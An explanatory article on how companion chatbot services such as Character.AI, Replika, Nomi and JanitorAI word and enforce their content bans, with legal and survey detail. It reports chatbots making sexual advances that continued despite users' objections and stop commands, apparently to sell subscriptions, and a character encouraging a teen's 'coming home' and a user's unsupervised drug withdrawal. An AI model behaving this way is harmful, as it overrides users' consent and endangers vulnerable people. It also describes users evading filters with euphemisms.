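# Content policies of companion chatbot services and how they are enforced

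## What a companion service is and where its rules apply

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product built around a lasting character and an ongoing relationship with the user. The character has a name, a personality, often a face and a voice, and some memory of earlier chats, so the conversation can continue for months with no task to complete. People use these products for company, for flirtation and sex, to rehearse conversations they dread, and very often to write stories in which they play a part. Well-known services include Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Nomi, JanitorAI and Chub AI. Each runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece in response to the text it receives.

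The operators, meaning the companies that run these services, forbid certain content, often in broad terms such as "harmful" or "objectionable". Enforcing these bans differs from moderating a social network, where users write the posts and the company decides which to remove. A companion service's own software writes one side of every conversation, and it may do so as a character that another user created, using a model that another company trained. Where a rule can be enforced depends on who supplies each part and on what happens between the user sending a message and the reply appearing.

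### What counts as a companion

*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship across many interactions. The statute excludes customer-service and productivity bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-operated speakers that build no relationship with their owner.

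New York's test is narrower. The system must retain information about the user between sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters (Rijo 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). A chatbot that never asks questions could therefore be a companion in California but not in New York. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, instead defines companions as chatbots that companies market as sources of friendship, emotional support, romance or relief from loneliness.

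These differences hardly matter for Replika or Character.AI, but they do for services at the edge of the category. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, on the Oregon and Washington laws that build on California's, warns that the definitions may cover more systems than operators expect. The obvious candidates are general assistants such as ChatGPT, since many people confide in them.

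### One companion, or millions of characters

Replika gives each user a single companion, an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps for *Playing Games with My Heart* and found that Nomi also centres on one relationship, though subscribers can create more companions. Nomi's users cannot share their characters. Only one user therefore sees each companion, and the operator has little to inspect except that user's settings and chats.

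Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI are closer to publishing platforms, where users write characters and other users talk to them. On Character.AI, a new character is public unless its creator chooses otherwise. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected the descriptions of 5,761,412 characters by 337,863 creators between April and August 2025. The median character among the 1,468 most popular had taken part in about 28.8 million message exchanges, compared with 796 in a random sample of 1,000. These operators can apply a rule to a character before anybody talks to it. They can also cover a large share of conversation by checking only the few most popular characters, though this leaves millions of others unchecked.

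Some apps mix the two designs. Paradot helps new users create a companion and then shows them companions that other people have made. The word "companion" also doesn't fit every use of these services. Kieserman and colleagues closely read 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts and concluded that many people use Character.AI for romantic roleplay and storytelling, which are closer to reading and writing fiction than to having a friend.

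### How many people use them

The best recent figures for any one service come from the bankruptcy case of Character.AI, which filed in October 2026 and is still running while a judge considers its sale. In a sworn declaration, its chief executive, Colin Adams, put its audience at about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) notes that Adams did not specify whether those numbers date from before or after the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s, a change it began in October 2025. Earlier audience counts exceeded 20 million. Accounts far outnumber active users. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports roughly 21 million US accounts with chat histories, over 2 million of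 them belonging to minors.

Character.AI is one of many companion apps. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. According to Rijo, that count covers only apps that earn revenue, and the top tenth of them earn 89% of the total. Rijo also reports that the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io has counted 4,346 companion apps.

Estimates of how many children use AI companions vary widely with the definition of a companion. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that 8% had ever used one, including 5% who had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, and fewer than 1% Chub AI or Nomi. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, cited by Rauh and colleagues, the figure was 72%. This ninefold gap is probably due to what each survey counted as a companion, since age and country can hardly account for it. In the Australian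 survey, 79% of the children had used a companion or a general assistant, and 54% of those, or about 43% of all the children surveyed, had used one for "companion-type purposes" such as talking about feelings or asking for advice on their health. The 8% figure is therefore a fair guide to the reach of companion apps but doesn't reliably show how many children confide in a chatbot.

### Who is involved

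Most legal duties fall on the operator. In California that is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, and the definition contains no condition about who built the model. Often the operator did not. Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, the four companies that answered eSafety's questions about July to September 2025, all relied at least partly on models from outside. Chai also had an external partner host one of its own models, and that partner checked users' messages but not the replies. The regulator's position is that a company using someone else's model may not know what went into it, but can still filter what users send and what the model returns, and is responsible for doing so. (The regulator published the companies' answers without testing them, which is worth bearing in mind wherever those answers are the evidence.)

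A character's creator writes the character definition, the text that sets which character the model plays. Character.AI requires only a name and an opening greeting, but creators can add a description, a longer definition and other settings. A basic keyword check screens for slurs and profanity as creators enter the text. The user then steers the conversation. When a reply goes wrong, the fault may lie with the platform, the creator or the user, and Kieserman and colleagues found no clear consensus on which of them to hold responsible.

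The app store takes no part in the conversation, but it decides whether to carry the app and displays an age rating. During the period eSafety examined, the four operators relied on those ratings, on users' stated ages, or on both to keep children out. This is weak protection, because developers declare the ratings themselves. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io found 306 companion apps available on both Google Play and Apple's App Store, and that 106 of them were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on Apple's store.

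### The path of one message

Suppose a user of a character platform is far into a gangster romance role-play with a character that a stranger wrote, and she types that she can't go on like this. She may be writing dialogue, or she may be talking about her own life.

Her text goes first to an input check, if the operator has one. This may be a blocklist, which looks for fixed words and phrases, or a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category such as self-harm. Character.AI told eSafety that it used both on most of its models. A blocklist would probably let this line through. If the check flags a message, the software can refuse it or show the user where to get help. Chai's system sends the message to a different model, which the company trained to decline flagged topics and to offer resources when the topic is self-harm.

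If the message passes, the operator's software assembles the text that the model will read, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the character definition, some of the conversation so far, and the new message. The operator can write rules directly into this text. After eSafety's reporting period, Nomi did this by adding to every companion a hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm and CSEA (the regulator's abbreviation for child sexual exploitation and abuse material or activity). But the model also reads the creator's character definition, which can conflict with the operator's instructions. For example, the operator may want the model to suggest a helpline when the creator has defined the character as a ruthless gangster, who would be unlikely to suggest one.

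The model then generates a reply. Nothing checks the text as it is generated, but operators have already influenced it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected examples to shape its behaviour. They can remove unwanted material from the examples or give unwanted replies a low score. Chai uses what it calls a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies during training.

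The finished reply may have to pass an output check before the user sees it. When Character.AI's filter blocks a reply, the user sees a pop-up warning to comply with the terms of service and community guidelines, even though the model wrote the reply.

A reply that passes the checks appears on the screen, and on most services the operator keeps a copy. That copy can outlast the company. Character.AI's adult users, for example, are due to find their chat histories intact under the new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Stored conversations can also be reviewed later, when a user reports one, a moderator reads it or a classifier scans the archive. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all told eSafety that they used old conversations to fine-tune their models, so a bad reply that gets through can influence later ones unless the operator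 filters it out of the training material. All three described some filtering of that kind.

An operator can enforce a ban through built-in safeguards or monitoring. Built-in safeguards shape what the model produces through the training data, fine-tuning, the scoring of replies in training and the system prompt. In monitoring, software or people inspect messages, replies or characters. Some monitoring runs in real time, as an inline filter at the input or output check, and can block a text before it goes any further. The rest happens after the user has read the text.

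When a built-in safeguard works, the model writes something else, so the operator has no incident to count and nobody to warn. Monitoring flags a particular conversation, which can lead to a suspension, a report to the authorities or a better filter. However, it requires software, and sometimes a stranger, to read people's most private messages. Review after the fact also comes too late for the first reader, though it can detect a pattern over several weeks that no single message would reveal. Operators can combine the methods. Chai, for example, uses a classifier to pick out a message and a specially trained model to answer it.

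### Which document binds whom

The terms of service are a contract that all users, including creators, accept in order to use the service. An operator can act against the account of anyone who breaks them. Community guidelines list forbidden content and conduct in more detail. The terms usually incorporate these guidelines, which makes them binding on the same people. Neither document binds the model, because it is not a party to the contract. If the model produces a sexual reply to an innocent question, the service contains forbidden content even though no user has broken the terms.

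Internal content standards, which are the operator's own instructions for staff, contractors and training, set out what the model may write. Staff and contractors have to follow them when they label examples, score replies or draft a system prompt, and the standards affect the model only through that work. Users do not agree to the standards and rarely get to read them. California requires operators to publish details of one part, their protocol for keeping suicide and self-harm content from users. The operator must also comply with its contracts with the model's supplier and the app store.

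The content an operator looks for may differ from what its public documents forbid. When eSafety sent out its questions in October 2025, Nomi's terms did not specifically prohibit generating CSEA, but Nomi used classifiers and keyword lists to detect it on some of its models. Chub AI's terms did not specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm, and the company neither looked for self-harm in users' messages nor acted on it. Yet it told the regulator, as all four companies did, that it considered such material unlawful or harmful.

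## How the bans are worded

Operators can usually act against content that their terms never name, because their lists of banned categories tend to end in a word broad enough to cover almost anything. Nomi, for instance, reserves the right to remove "unlawful, defamatory, harassing, abusive, or otherwise objectionable" content. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes that line in a comparison of the terms and privacy policies of six romantic AI services, three Western and three Chinese. Nomi gave the least detail of the six about how it handles such content. Other operators write far more, but their clauses have most of the same parts.

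### The parts of a content clause

A clause banning content normally starts with a list of categories that mixes crimes, civil wrongs such as defamation, and matters of taste. In its August 2025 terms, the companion service Endearing forbids content that offers medical or legal advice, disrupts its servers, or uses a real person's likeness without permission (parody and public commentary are exempt).

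The same list ends in a catch-all covering anything that "in the sole judgment of Endearing, is objectionable", and anything that may expose the company or its users to "any harm or liability". This effectively makes the earlier items examples. The *Community Guidelines* for AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game narrated by a language model, are similarly open-ended. The company describes its examples as "for illustrative purposes only" and leaves grey areas to its moderators.

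Without the words "sole judgment", a user who lost a character could argue that it was not objectionable, and a court could form its own view. The phrase limits the question to whether the company judged the character objectionable, and removing it shows that the company did. JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary* says more directly that "Moderation decisions are final" and that the category a moderator cites is "not subject to semantic dispute". Character.AI's terms of 27 August 2025 let the company close an account for any reason, including a perceived breach of the terms' "spirit", according to Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review that quotes the contract.

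Operators also reserve a right to inspect content without promising to use it, so readers of their policies learn very little about what they actually do. Runway, which makes AI video tools, "may, but is not obligated to" monitor its service and review users' reports, according to *Content Moderation and Account Termination*, a page by ConductAtlas, a firm that tracks company policies. Operators hedge because a firm promise to remove harmful content could give users a claim for breach of contract whenever a filter missed something. All six services that Zhan and colleagues studied claimed that they would intervene against unlawful or inappropriate content, but only Maoxiang, one of the Chinese apps, mentioned who might review it, which was outside contractors.

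The last standard part is the company's right to change everything above it. Yumina's *Terms of Use* include any further guidelines the company may post "from time to time", so it can add bans without changing the contract. Rauh and colleagues, who read the terms of Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky alongside their tests of the apps, found that all but Replika's let changes take effect immediately and without notice. Character.AI gives 30 days' notice of material changes, according to Terms.Law. JanitorAI promises only to "strive to notify" users of significant changes, and treats continued use as agreement. For most users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, a new date at the top of the terms counts as notice. But Grok was also the only one of the six services in Zhan and colleagues' sample with a public archive of its old terms, so users of the other five would struggle to show what the rules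 were when they allegedly broke them.

Companion operators, unlike social networks, also need a rule covering what the model writes. Storychat's *User Guide* forbids users to steer a character towards prohibited content. The company admits that it "cannot guarantee that it will never appear", asks users to report it when it does, and adds that its appearance "does not make it permitted". Under this wording, users are at fault for steering the model but not for merely receiving prohibited content. Other contracts are harsher. Rauh and colleagues read five and found that all contained clauses implying that users alone are responsible for how the service functions, including the model's output and their own safety.

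### Where "objectionable" comes from

In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a defamatory message board post, largely because the company screened what users wrote there. The ruling made screening posts legally riskier than not screening them. Congress removed that added risk in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from civil liability when it restricts, in good faith, material that it "considers to be obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable".

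Nomi's clause also ends in "otherwise objectionable". So did an earlier version of Character.AI's terms, which banned "vulgar, obscene, pornographic… or otherwise objectionable" content, as quoted in Nerds Chalk's *Can You Get Banned From Character AI*. The statute also relies on the service's own judgment, since it covers material the service "considers" objectionable, and Endearing's clause similarly leaves the decision to Endearing's "sole judgment". Section 230 doesn't require a contract to repeat its language, so the resemblance doesn't prove that anyone copied it. But a lawyer has an obvious motive to copy it, because a removal under a clause that uses the statute's word looks like the kind of removal that the statute protects.

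In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that "otherwise objectionable" in Section 230(c)(2) does not cover software that a company blocks to hurt a competitor. Subsection (c)(2) concerns decisions to take material down, which leaves open whether Section 230 protects anything a chatbot writes.

App stores give operators a more immediate reason to use the word "objectionable". Apple's App Review Guidelines have a section headed "Objectionable Content" and require apps that carry users' content to have a way to filter objectionable material. Google Play's policy on user-generated content goes further, requiring developers to define objectionable content and prohibit it in their own terms or user policies. An app on Google Play with characters written by users must therefore have some ban of this kind. Storychat lists three of Apple's guidelines by number among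 the rules it follows, along with Google's policies and the requirements of payment processors, so part of what its users agree to was written to satisfy those companies.

Much of the rest of the vocabulary comes from social media. Twitch's terms, in an extract quoted by ConductAtlas, list "libelous, defamatory, obscene, pornographic, abusive, harassing, threatening, hateful" and then "objectionable". Twitch limits "objectionable" to content that is objectionable with respect to race, religion, gender or another listed trait, while Nomi's and Endearing's clauses have no such limit. Some of the shared vocabulary also suits companion chatbots poorly. Endearing forbids content that "restricts or inhibits any other person" from enjoying the service, which makes sense in a chat room but is hard to apply to a private conversation with only one person in it.

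Social networks have mostly dealt with AI by extending their existing rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined policy pages collected from 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. It found that 27 platforms described how they govern AI-generated content, and 25 of these applied their existing content rules to it. SoundCloud, a typical case, added the words "including through artificial intelligence" to its ban on impersonation.

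This works fairly well for a social network, where a person still decides to post the fake recording and can be held responsible for it. When a companion chatbot produces a forbidden reply, nobody has posted anything. Companion services are more like the 17 platforms that offered their own AI tools, 14 of which described controls on what the tools produce or how users share it.

### Broad categories, a glossary and a rating scale

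Character.AI's community guidelines ban broad categories of content, with a sentence or two on each subject. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes the guidelines from a copy captured in May 2026, and found the same text in October. One passage bans promoting or depicting "real-world violence, torture, gore, animal abuse", terrorism or extremist ideas. Another bans pornographic content and nudity, with no exception for adults, as well as child exploitation and grooming.

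The guidelines are easy to read, but their brevity makes them hard to apply. For example, it is unclear whether "real-world" describes only the violence or also the torture and gore. If it describes only the violence, a torture scene in an invented gangster story breaks the rules, but if it describes all three, the scene may be allowed. ConductAtlas similarly notes that the guidelines as a whole do not define where permissible storytelling ends and prohibited promotion of violence begins. The company decides where that line is when it enforces them.

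JanitorAI tries to draw such lines in advance. Its glossary divides the rules into twelve subjects, including "Family Content" and "Real Life Tragedies", and the company explains them in separate articles. Under one of these, *Suicide And Self-harm*, updated in April 2026, a character may have suicidal thoughts or a history of suicide attempts if the story treats them seriously. The story may not present suicide as "positive, inevitable, justified, or glamorous" or describe methods. An image may show faint scars but nothing more graphic. Telling a user to "jump" is a violation even as a joke. Character.AI's policy on the subject prohibits "promotion, glorification, or encouragement" and mentions extreme fitness content and body shaming as examples, but it doesn't make clear whether a character may have survived a suicide attempt.

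JanitorAI's rules also depend on where content appears. *Hate And Discrimination* allows prejudice inside a story, such as orcs who discriminate against elves, as long as the creator adds the right tags and warnings. Discriminatory content outside a character's own text breaks the rules, even as a joke. For reviews and comments, JanitorAI lists specific forbidden sentences, such as "I stabbed them", and the ban also covers remarks about fictional characters.

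These detailed rules still leave the company considerable discretion. JanitorAI can remove content that is "vague, misleading, or deliberately ambiguous", or that contradicts itself, whether or not it falls under any of the twelve subjects. Moderators give a general reason when they remove something, but the company refuses to explain decisions in "granular or technical detail" or to disclose its "internal moderation standards". In the company's own example, a moderator may cite "Bestiality" when removing an imaginary creature that looks too much like a real animal, and the creator may get no further explanation.

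AI Dungeon instead rates content by the audience it suits. Creators give each published scenario one of four ratings: Everyone, Teen, Mature (17 and over) or Unrated, which covers adult material and anything nobody has rated. An automated tool suggests a rating, but the creator is responsible for choosing it. The company defines each rating under four headings (violence, romance, language and themes), with comparisons to film and game ratings and many examples, such as *The Hobbit* for Teen and *The Godfather* for Mature.

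Some of the rating tests are mechanical: one instance of strong language makes a scenario at least Teen, any mention of a succubus makes it at least Mature, and the acronym "NSFW" makes it Unrated. Others require judgement. A story about a toxic relationship is rated Mature if it clearly presents the manipulation as bad, and Unrated if it romanticises it. A separate list covers content banned at every rating, such as hate speech and the glorification of suicide.

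A rating scale lets the company allow some content for adults instead of banning it. The ratings apply only to what users publish. AI Dungeon does not moderate scenarios that users keep private or unlisted for their own use, except to block content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The ratings also do not limit what the model writes. They describe a scenario as its creator published it, and the story that follows can go beyond the rating unless the player changes a separate safety setting.

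### NSFW switches

Several services have creators label sexual or otherwise explicit material, then hide it until an adult chooses to see it. Storychat offers "dark, intense, romantic, and emotionally complex themes" to users aged 18 or over who turn off its Content Sensitivity Filter on its website. Storychat probably put the setting there partly because of Apple's guidelines. Under those guidelines, an app that displays users' content from a web-based service may include incidental NSFW material only if the app hides it by default and the user turns it on through the website.

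When a ban depends on a switch, such as an NSFW setting, the same scene can be acceptable for one user and forbidden for another. Moderators therefore have to check the label as well as the content, and a wrong label is itself a breach. Under its earlier guidelines, AI Dungeon could apply the NSFW setting to unlabelled explicit content instead of deleting it. Services also tend to end up with several labels. ISEKAI ZERO's *Content Creator Guide* has one chapter on 18+ tagging, another on a "Smut" tag, and a third on underage characters and an "SFW Only" tag. JanitorAI has a "Dead Dove" tag, a fan fiction term for stories whose disturbing content is exactly what the warning says.

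Storychat has a user setting for sexual content, but no setting permits sexual depictions of minors. Character.AI's guidelines offer no such setting and ban pornography for everyone. The two services therefore differ more than their shared disapproval of "objectionable" material suggests.

### What some terms leave out

In October 2025, eSafety found gaps in the terms of both Nomi and Chub AI. Nomi's terms referred to unlawful and pornographic material but did not specifically prohibit generating CSEA or giving instructions for suicide or self-harm. Chub AI's terms banned generating CSEA but did not specifically ban encouraging self-harm and did not mention pornography.

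Both companies could still have acted despite these gaps. Nomi, for example, could have removed CSEA as "unlawful" and self-harm instructions as "otherwise objectionable", but users would not have found either subject named in its terms. The omissions also affect the statistics, since a low count of breaches can mean either that little went wrong or that the terms did not cover the subject. eSafety asked each company how many user reports it had confirmed as breaches of its terms between July and September 2025. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 about pornography and 642 about self-harm. Chub AI has no figure in either category, and eSafety notes that the service's terms did not mention these subjects.

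Terms can also fall behind an operator's practices. In July 2026, months after Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s, Terms.Law found that the published terms still set the minimum age at 13 in most countries and did not mention the change.

### When a detailed rule is worth writing

Lawyers have long argued about how precise a prohibition should be. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, treats the choice as a question of cost. A rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what counts as a breach. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. Somebody has to work out what speed is acceptable either way, but with a rule they do it once, before anyone drives, rather than again in each case.

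A rule therefore costs more to write and less to apply. Let Dr and Ds be the costs of drafting the rule and the standard, and Ar and As the costs of deciding one case under each. For n decisions, the rule costs Dr + n × Ar and the standard costs Ds + n × As. The two totals are equal at

n* = (Dr − Ds) / (As − Ar)

and beyond that number of decisions the rule is cheaper.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed policy costs $50,000 to draft and $0.10 per decision to apply, while a vague one costs $5,000 to draft and $1.00 per decision. The break-even point, n*, is $45,000 divided by $0.90, or 50,000 decisions, where either policy costs $55,000 in total. An operator that makes 10,000 decisions would spend $51,000 with the detailed policy and $15,000 with the vague one. At a million decisions, it would spend $150,000 with the detailed policy and $1,005,000 with the vague one.

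A large companion service that checks messages passes the 50,000 threshold very quickly. The median character among Character.AI's most popular had taken part in about 28.8 million exchanges, so checking each of them would exceed the threshold more than 500 times over. On Kaplow's reasoning, such an operator ought to have detailed rules somewhere, most naturally where it makes decisions in bulk, such as in the instructions for moderators or for the people who label training examples. A company relies on the exact words of its public terms mainly when a user disputes a decision or sues. This happens far less often, and for a small number of cases a standard that takes little effort to write is the better choice. Broad public terms and detailed private rules are therefore roughly what one would expect from a big service under Kaplow's model. JanitorAI refers to internal standards, and Meta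 wrote long ones for its chatbots.

The prediction is different for small operators. A company that reviews few cases saves money by writing a vague one-sentence ban, and it spends nothing on applying the ban if nobody enforces it. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation when eSafety asked.

If a language model could apply the vague policy for $0.20 a case instead of $1.00, the break-even point n* would rise from 50,000 to 450,000 cases. This would weaken the financial argument for writing everything down.

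Cost cannot explain why operators keep their detailed standards secret, because once they have paid for the standards, putting them on a web page is almost free. In his full analysis, Kaplow also counts the effort people spend working out what the law requires, which published rules reduce. But users make that effort, so the operator has little reason to reduce it. The operator may also want to hide its exact limits from people who would exploit them, avoid embarrassment, or stay free to change the standards quietly. Operators can still choose to publish their standards. ISEKAI ZERO describes its public creator guide as a consolidation of its official policies and its "internal moderation guidelines", and the guide includes pictures of rejected characters.

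### The case for broad wording, and against it

The best reason for a catch-all ban is that nobody can list in advance everything that millions of users and a language model will produce. People can also use a list to see exactly what to work around. JanitorAI names "unalive", a euphemism that spread because word filters missed it, but it also bans "coded language" in general, since the next euphemism will be different. Ages are a harder case, because if the rule only required characters to be 18, a creator could write "18" at the top and describe a child underneath. JanitorAI therefore lets moderators remove any character with "vague or contradictory age coding". A more precise rule would probably work less well than this standard.

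This argument applies only to what the drafters could not foresee, so it does not justify leaving out self-harm or CSEA, which every operator of a companion service can foresee. Adding a line on each takes very little effort and does not weaken the catch-all.

Broad bans leave borderline cases unclear. A creator who cannot tell where the limit is will either avoid a whole subject or publish without knowing whether the work is allowed. Two moderators can also reach opposite decisions about the same character without either misreading the text. ISEKAI ZERO apparently gets this complaint often, because its guide has a chapter called "But I See Other Stories That Passed…". More detailed wording helps with both problems but causes other mistakes, such as when a ban on "I stabbed them" catches a remark about a fictional duel.

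The most serious objection in Europe may be legal. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard clause does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including clauses that give the supplier the exclusive right to interpret the contract, let it end the contract at its discretion when the consumer has no such right, or let it change the terms without a valid reason stated in the contract. The phrase "sole judgment" comes close to the first of these. The rule on changes is looser for open-ended contracts if the supplier gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave, so a change with 30 days' warning should be easier to defend than one that takes effect at once.

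Rauh and colleagues see the terms of the five apps they studied as part of a wider pattern of AI services breaking EU consumer law. They want the proposed Digital Fairness Act to extend the list of unfair terms to cover generative AI. *AI Companions* (2026), an AI Accountability Lab policy briefing based on the same research, reports that Replika's terms are governed by California law and Nomi's by Maryland law, and that neither acknowledges users' local rights. Such a clause generally cannot deprive EU consumers of the protection they have at home when a company directs its business at their country. That protection still has to be enforced, and in July 2026 the AI Accountability Lab knew of two data-protection cases against companion apps, both in Italy, and no consumer-protection investigations.

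## What the bans mean for a chatbot meant to discuss anything

Content rules for social networks assume that a person wrote the post and that other people will see it. In a companion chat, software writes half the text, and usually only the user reads it. Even so, according to Terms.Law, Character.AI's terms read more like those of a social media platform than those of current AI assistants. An operator that applies such rules to a companion chat can end up blaming a user for something the model wrote, or missing a dangerous reply because no single sentence in it breaks a rule.

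### The terms bind the user, but the model writes half the text

The model is not a party to the terms, so someone else has to be responsible for what it writes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that social networks enforce rules on their users, whereas a company that offers a chatbot is arguably speaking in its own voice. They expect the company to set stricter standards for its model than a social network sets for its users, similar to the instructions an employer gives staff who deal with the public.

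Character platforms host characters that users wrote, much as the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own hosts stories, but they also supply the model that generates every character's replies. A rule addressed only to users doesn't cover those replies, which are the part the company has the most control over.

Punishing a user can stop her from asking for forbidden text, but it achieves nothing if the character produced the text unprompted, and the model may well write the same thing to the next person. It is often hard to tell from one reply whether the user asked for it. The Reddit users whose posts Kieserman and colleagues read had the same trouble. One asked what a user had done to make a character act aggressively. Others blamed creators who didn't understand the tools, and some creators warned in their characters' greetings that they couldn't fully control what the characters might say.

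### Fiction, confession or request

If a user role-playing a gangster romance types that she can't go on like this, a friend sitting next to her would probably know whether she meant it or was speaking in character. Leibo and colleagues observe that users know who made a chatbot and why they are talking to it, while the chatbot has no information about them beyond what they type. They argue that with so little context, the only safe course is to keep the language as bland as possible, which is why many chatbots sound like corporate helplines. An assistant can still be useful when it writes this way, but a chatbot playing a gangster is not much use if its language is bland.

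Companion chatbots keep some memory of earlier chats, so they have more context than most chatbots for judging whether a message is fiction. But a record of several months of role-play doesn't show which parts were true, and some messages are both fiction and confession. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Reddit user who uses an AI character to re-enact situations that previously triggered mental health episodes. The user sees the character as a safe partner to practise with and considers the practice important to recovery. A filter that blocked those scenes as harmful would take away something the user finds therapeutic.

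A dangerous exchange may also contain no dangerous words. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, asked a Character.AI character, "What if I told you I could come home right now?", allegedly seconds before he died by suicide. The character replied, "Please do, my sweet king," according to *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026). When his family sued, Character.AI argued, among other things, that the final conversation did not mention suicide. Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, answered that people don't have to use the word for others to know what they mean (quoted in Guo, *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, 2025). That is true of people who know the speaker, but a filter that processed only those two lines would probably classify them as a reunion in a love story.

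### Nobody else is there to offend

Many content rules exist to protect bystanders, such as people who come across an obscene post they never asked to see. A private chat has no bystanders, and the user has usually chosen the character. In its guidelines, Character.AI justifies its ban on promoting self-harm partly on the ground that such content "can be triggering", but in a private chat it could trigger only the user, who is helping to write the scene.

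A strict reading of the rules on violence would also catch a good deal of what people come for. Kieserman and colleagues found violence or abuse in the descriptions of 22% of the 1,468 most popular Character.AI characters, compared with 12% in their random sample. About 8% of the popular ones belonged to organised crime, including "Mafia Boss Fling", which had taken part in nearly 134 million message exchanges. (These figures describe what creators wrote, which was seldom very graphic. The researchers did not see the conversations.)

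Leibo and colleagues offer a better model for this kind of talk than the public forum. They argue that what counts as appropriate among strangers depends on the approval or disapproval of third parties, while among friends and family it depends on the history of the people involved, who enforce it themselves. They place companion chatbots in this second group. Two friends can share a joke that would appal a stranger, but it stops being acceptable once one of them has asked the other to stop. By that standard, whether a sexual message is appropriate depends mainly on whether the person receiving it wants it, and many of Replika's users did not want the ones they received.

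### Unwanted advances from Replika

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched Replika's app reviews for complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. They started with 154,315 English-language reviews from the US Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They discarded reviews of fewer than six tokens (words or pieces of words) because these gave too little context, and reviews of more than 68 to limit the cost of labelling. They then used software that detects the tone of a text to pick out the 35,105 negative reviews.

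Two people labelled 500 reviews by hand for harassment, meaning any unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Their labels agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.994 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then had two OpenAI models label the same reviews and measured agreement with the human labels using a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa. GPT-4 scored 0.837 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.799. GPT-4 was much more expensive, so they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort all 35,105 reviews, and it flagged 1,040. The human annotators read all of these and rejected 240 as false positives, which left 800.

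Two researchers developed 13 codes to classify what had happened in each case and tested them on random 10% samples of the 800 reviews. After three rounds, their agreement on every code was at least 0.64, and one of them coded the remaining reviews. Seven of the codes describe the chatbot's behaviour. A review could receive more than one code, so the counts add up to more than 800.

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
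|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances followed by a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, stop commands or downvotes that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

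Some reviewers had used every control in the app. One had chosen the "brother" relationship to avoid flirtation, but the companion flirted anyway. Even people who had paid for a romantic partner complained that it went further than they wanted. A list of forbidden content can't solve this problem, because the same flirtatious message may be what one subscriber paid for and harassment to another. The researchers therefore recommend designing for consent, by letting users set limits at the start and providing a safeword that reliably ends a scene.

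Several reviewers said they received a blurred sexual image and then an invitation to pay to see it. If the app made these advances to sell subscriptions, as these reviewers believed, no rule about users' conduct could have prevented them. Another 21 reviewers identified themselves as minors.

The study can't show how common any of this was. The 800 reviews are 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all those collected, but neither figure is the share of users who experienced harassment, because people who write reviews are not typical users. Someone upset may be more likely to write one, while someone embarrassed may just delete the app. The researchers probably also missed some complaints, because they discarded the longest reviews and did not read the roughly 34,000 that GPT-3.5 Turbo had not flagged. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, an article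 publicising the study, reports that 22% of users experienced persistent disregard for their boundaries, but the figure is 22% of the 800 reviews.

The reviews are more informative about timing. Complaints of harassment peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews in December 2022, when Replika began letting male avatars send erotic selfies, and fell after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. The peak came just before the press covered the story, so publicity is unlikely to explain it. Afsaneh Razi, a co-author, thinks the underlying cause was probably that the company trained the model on its users' conversations without screening out harmful ones. This is plausible, but the study examined only reviews and can't confirm it.

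### Advice that shifts over a hundred messages

When a user was about to reduce her antidepressants without her doctor's agreement, a character on Character.AI told her, "That takes incredible courage." Nothing in that sentence would alert a moderator, because it would be a kind thing to say to somebody who had just applied for a job.

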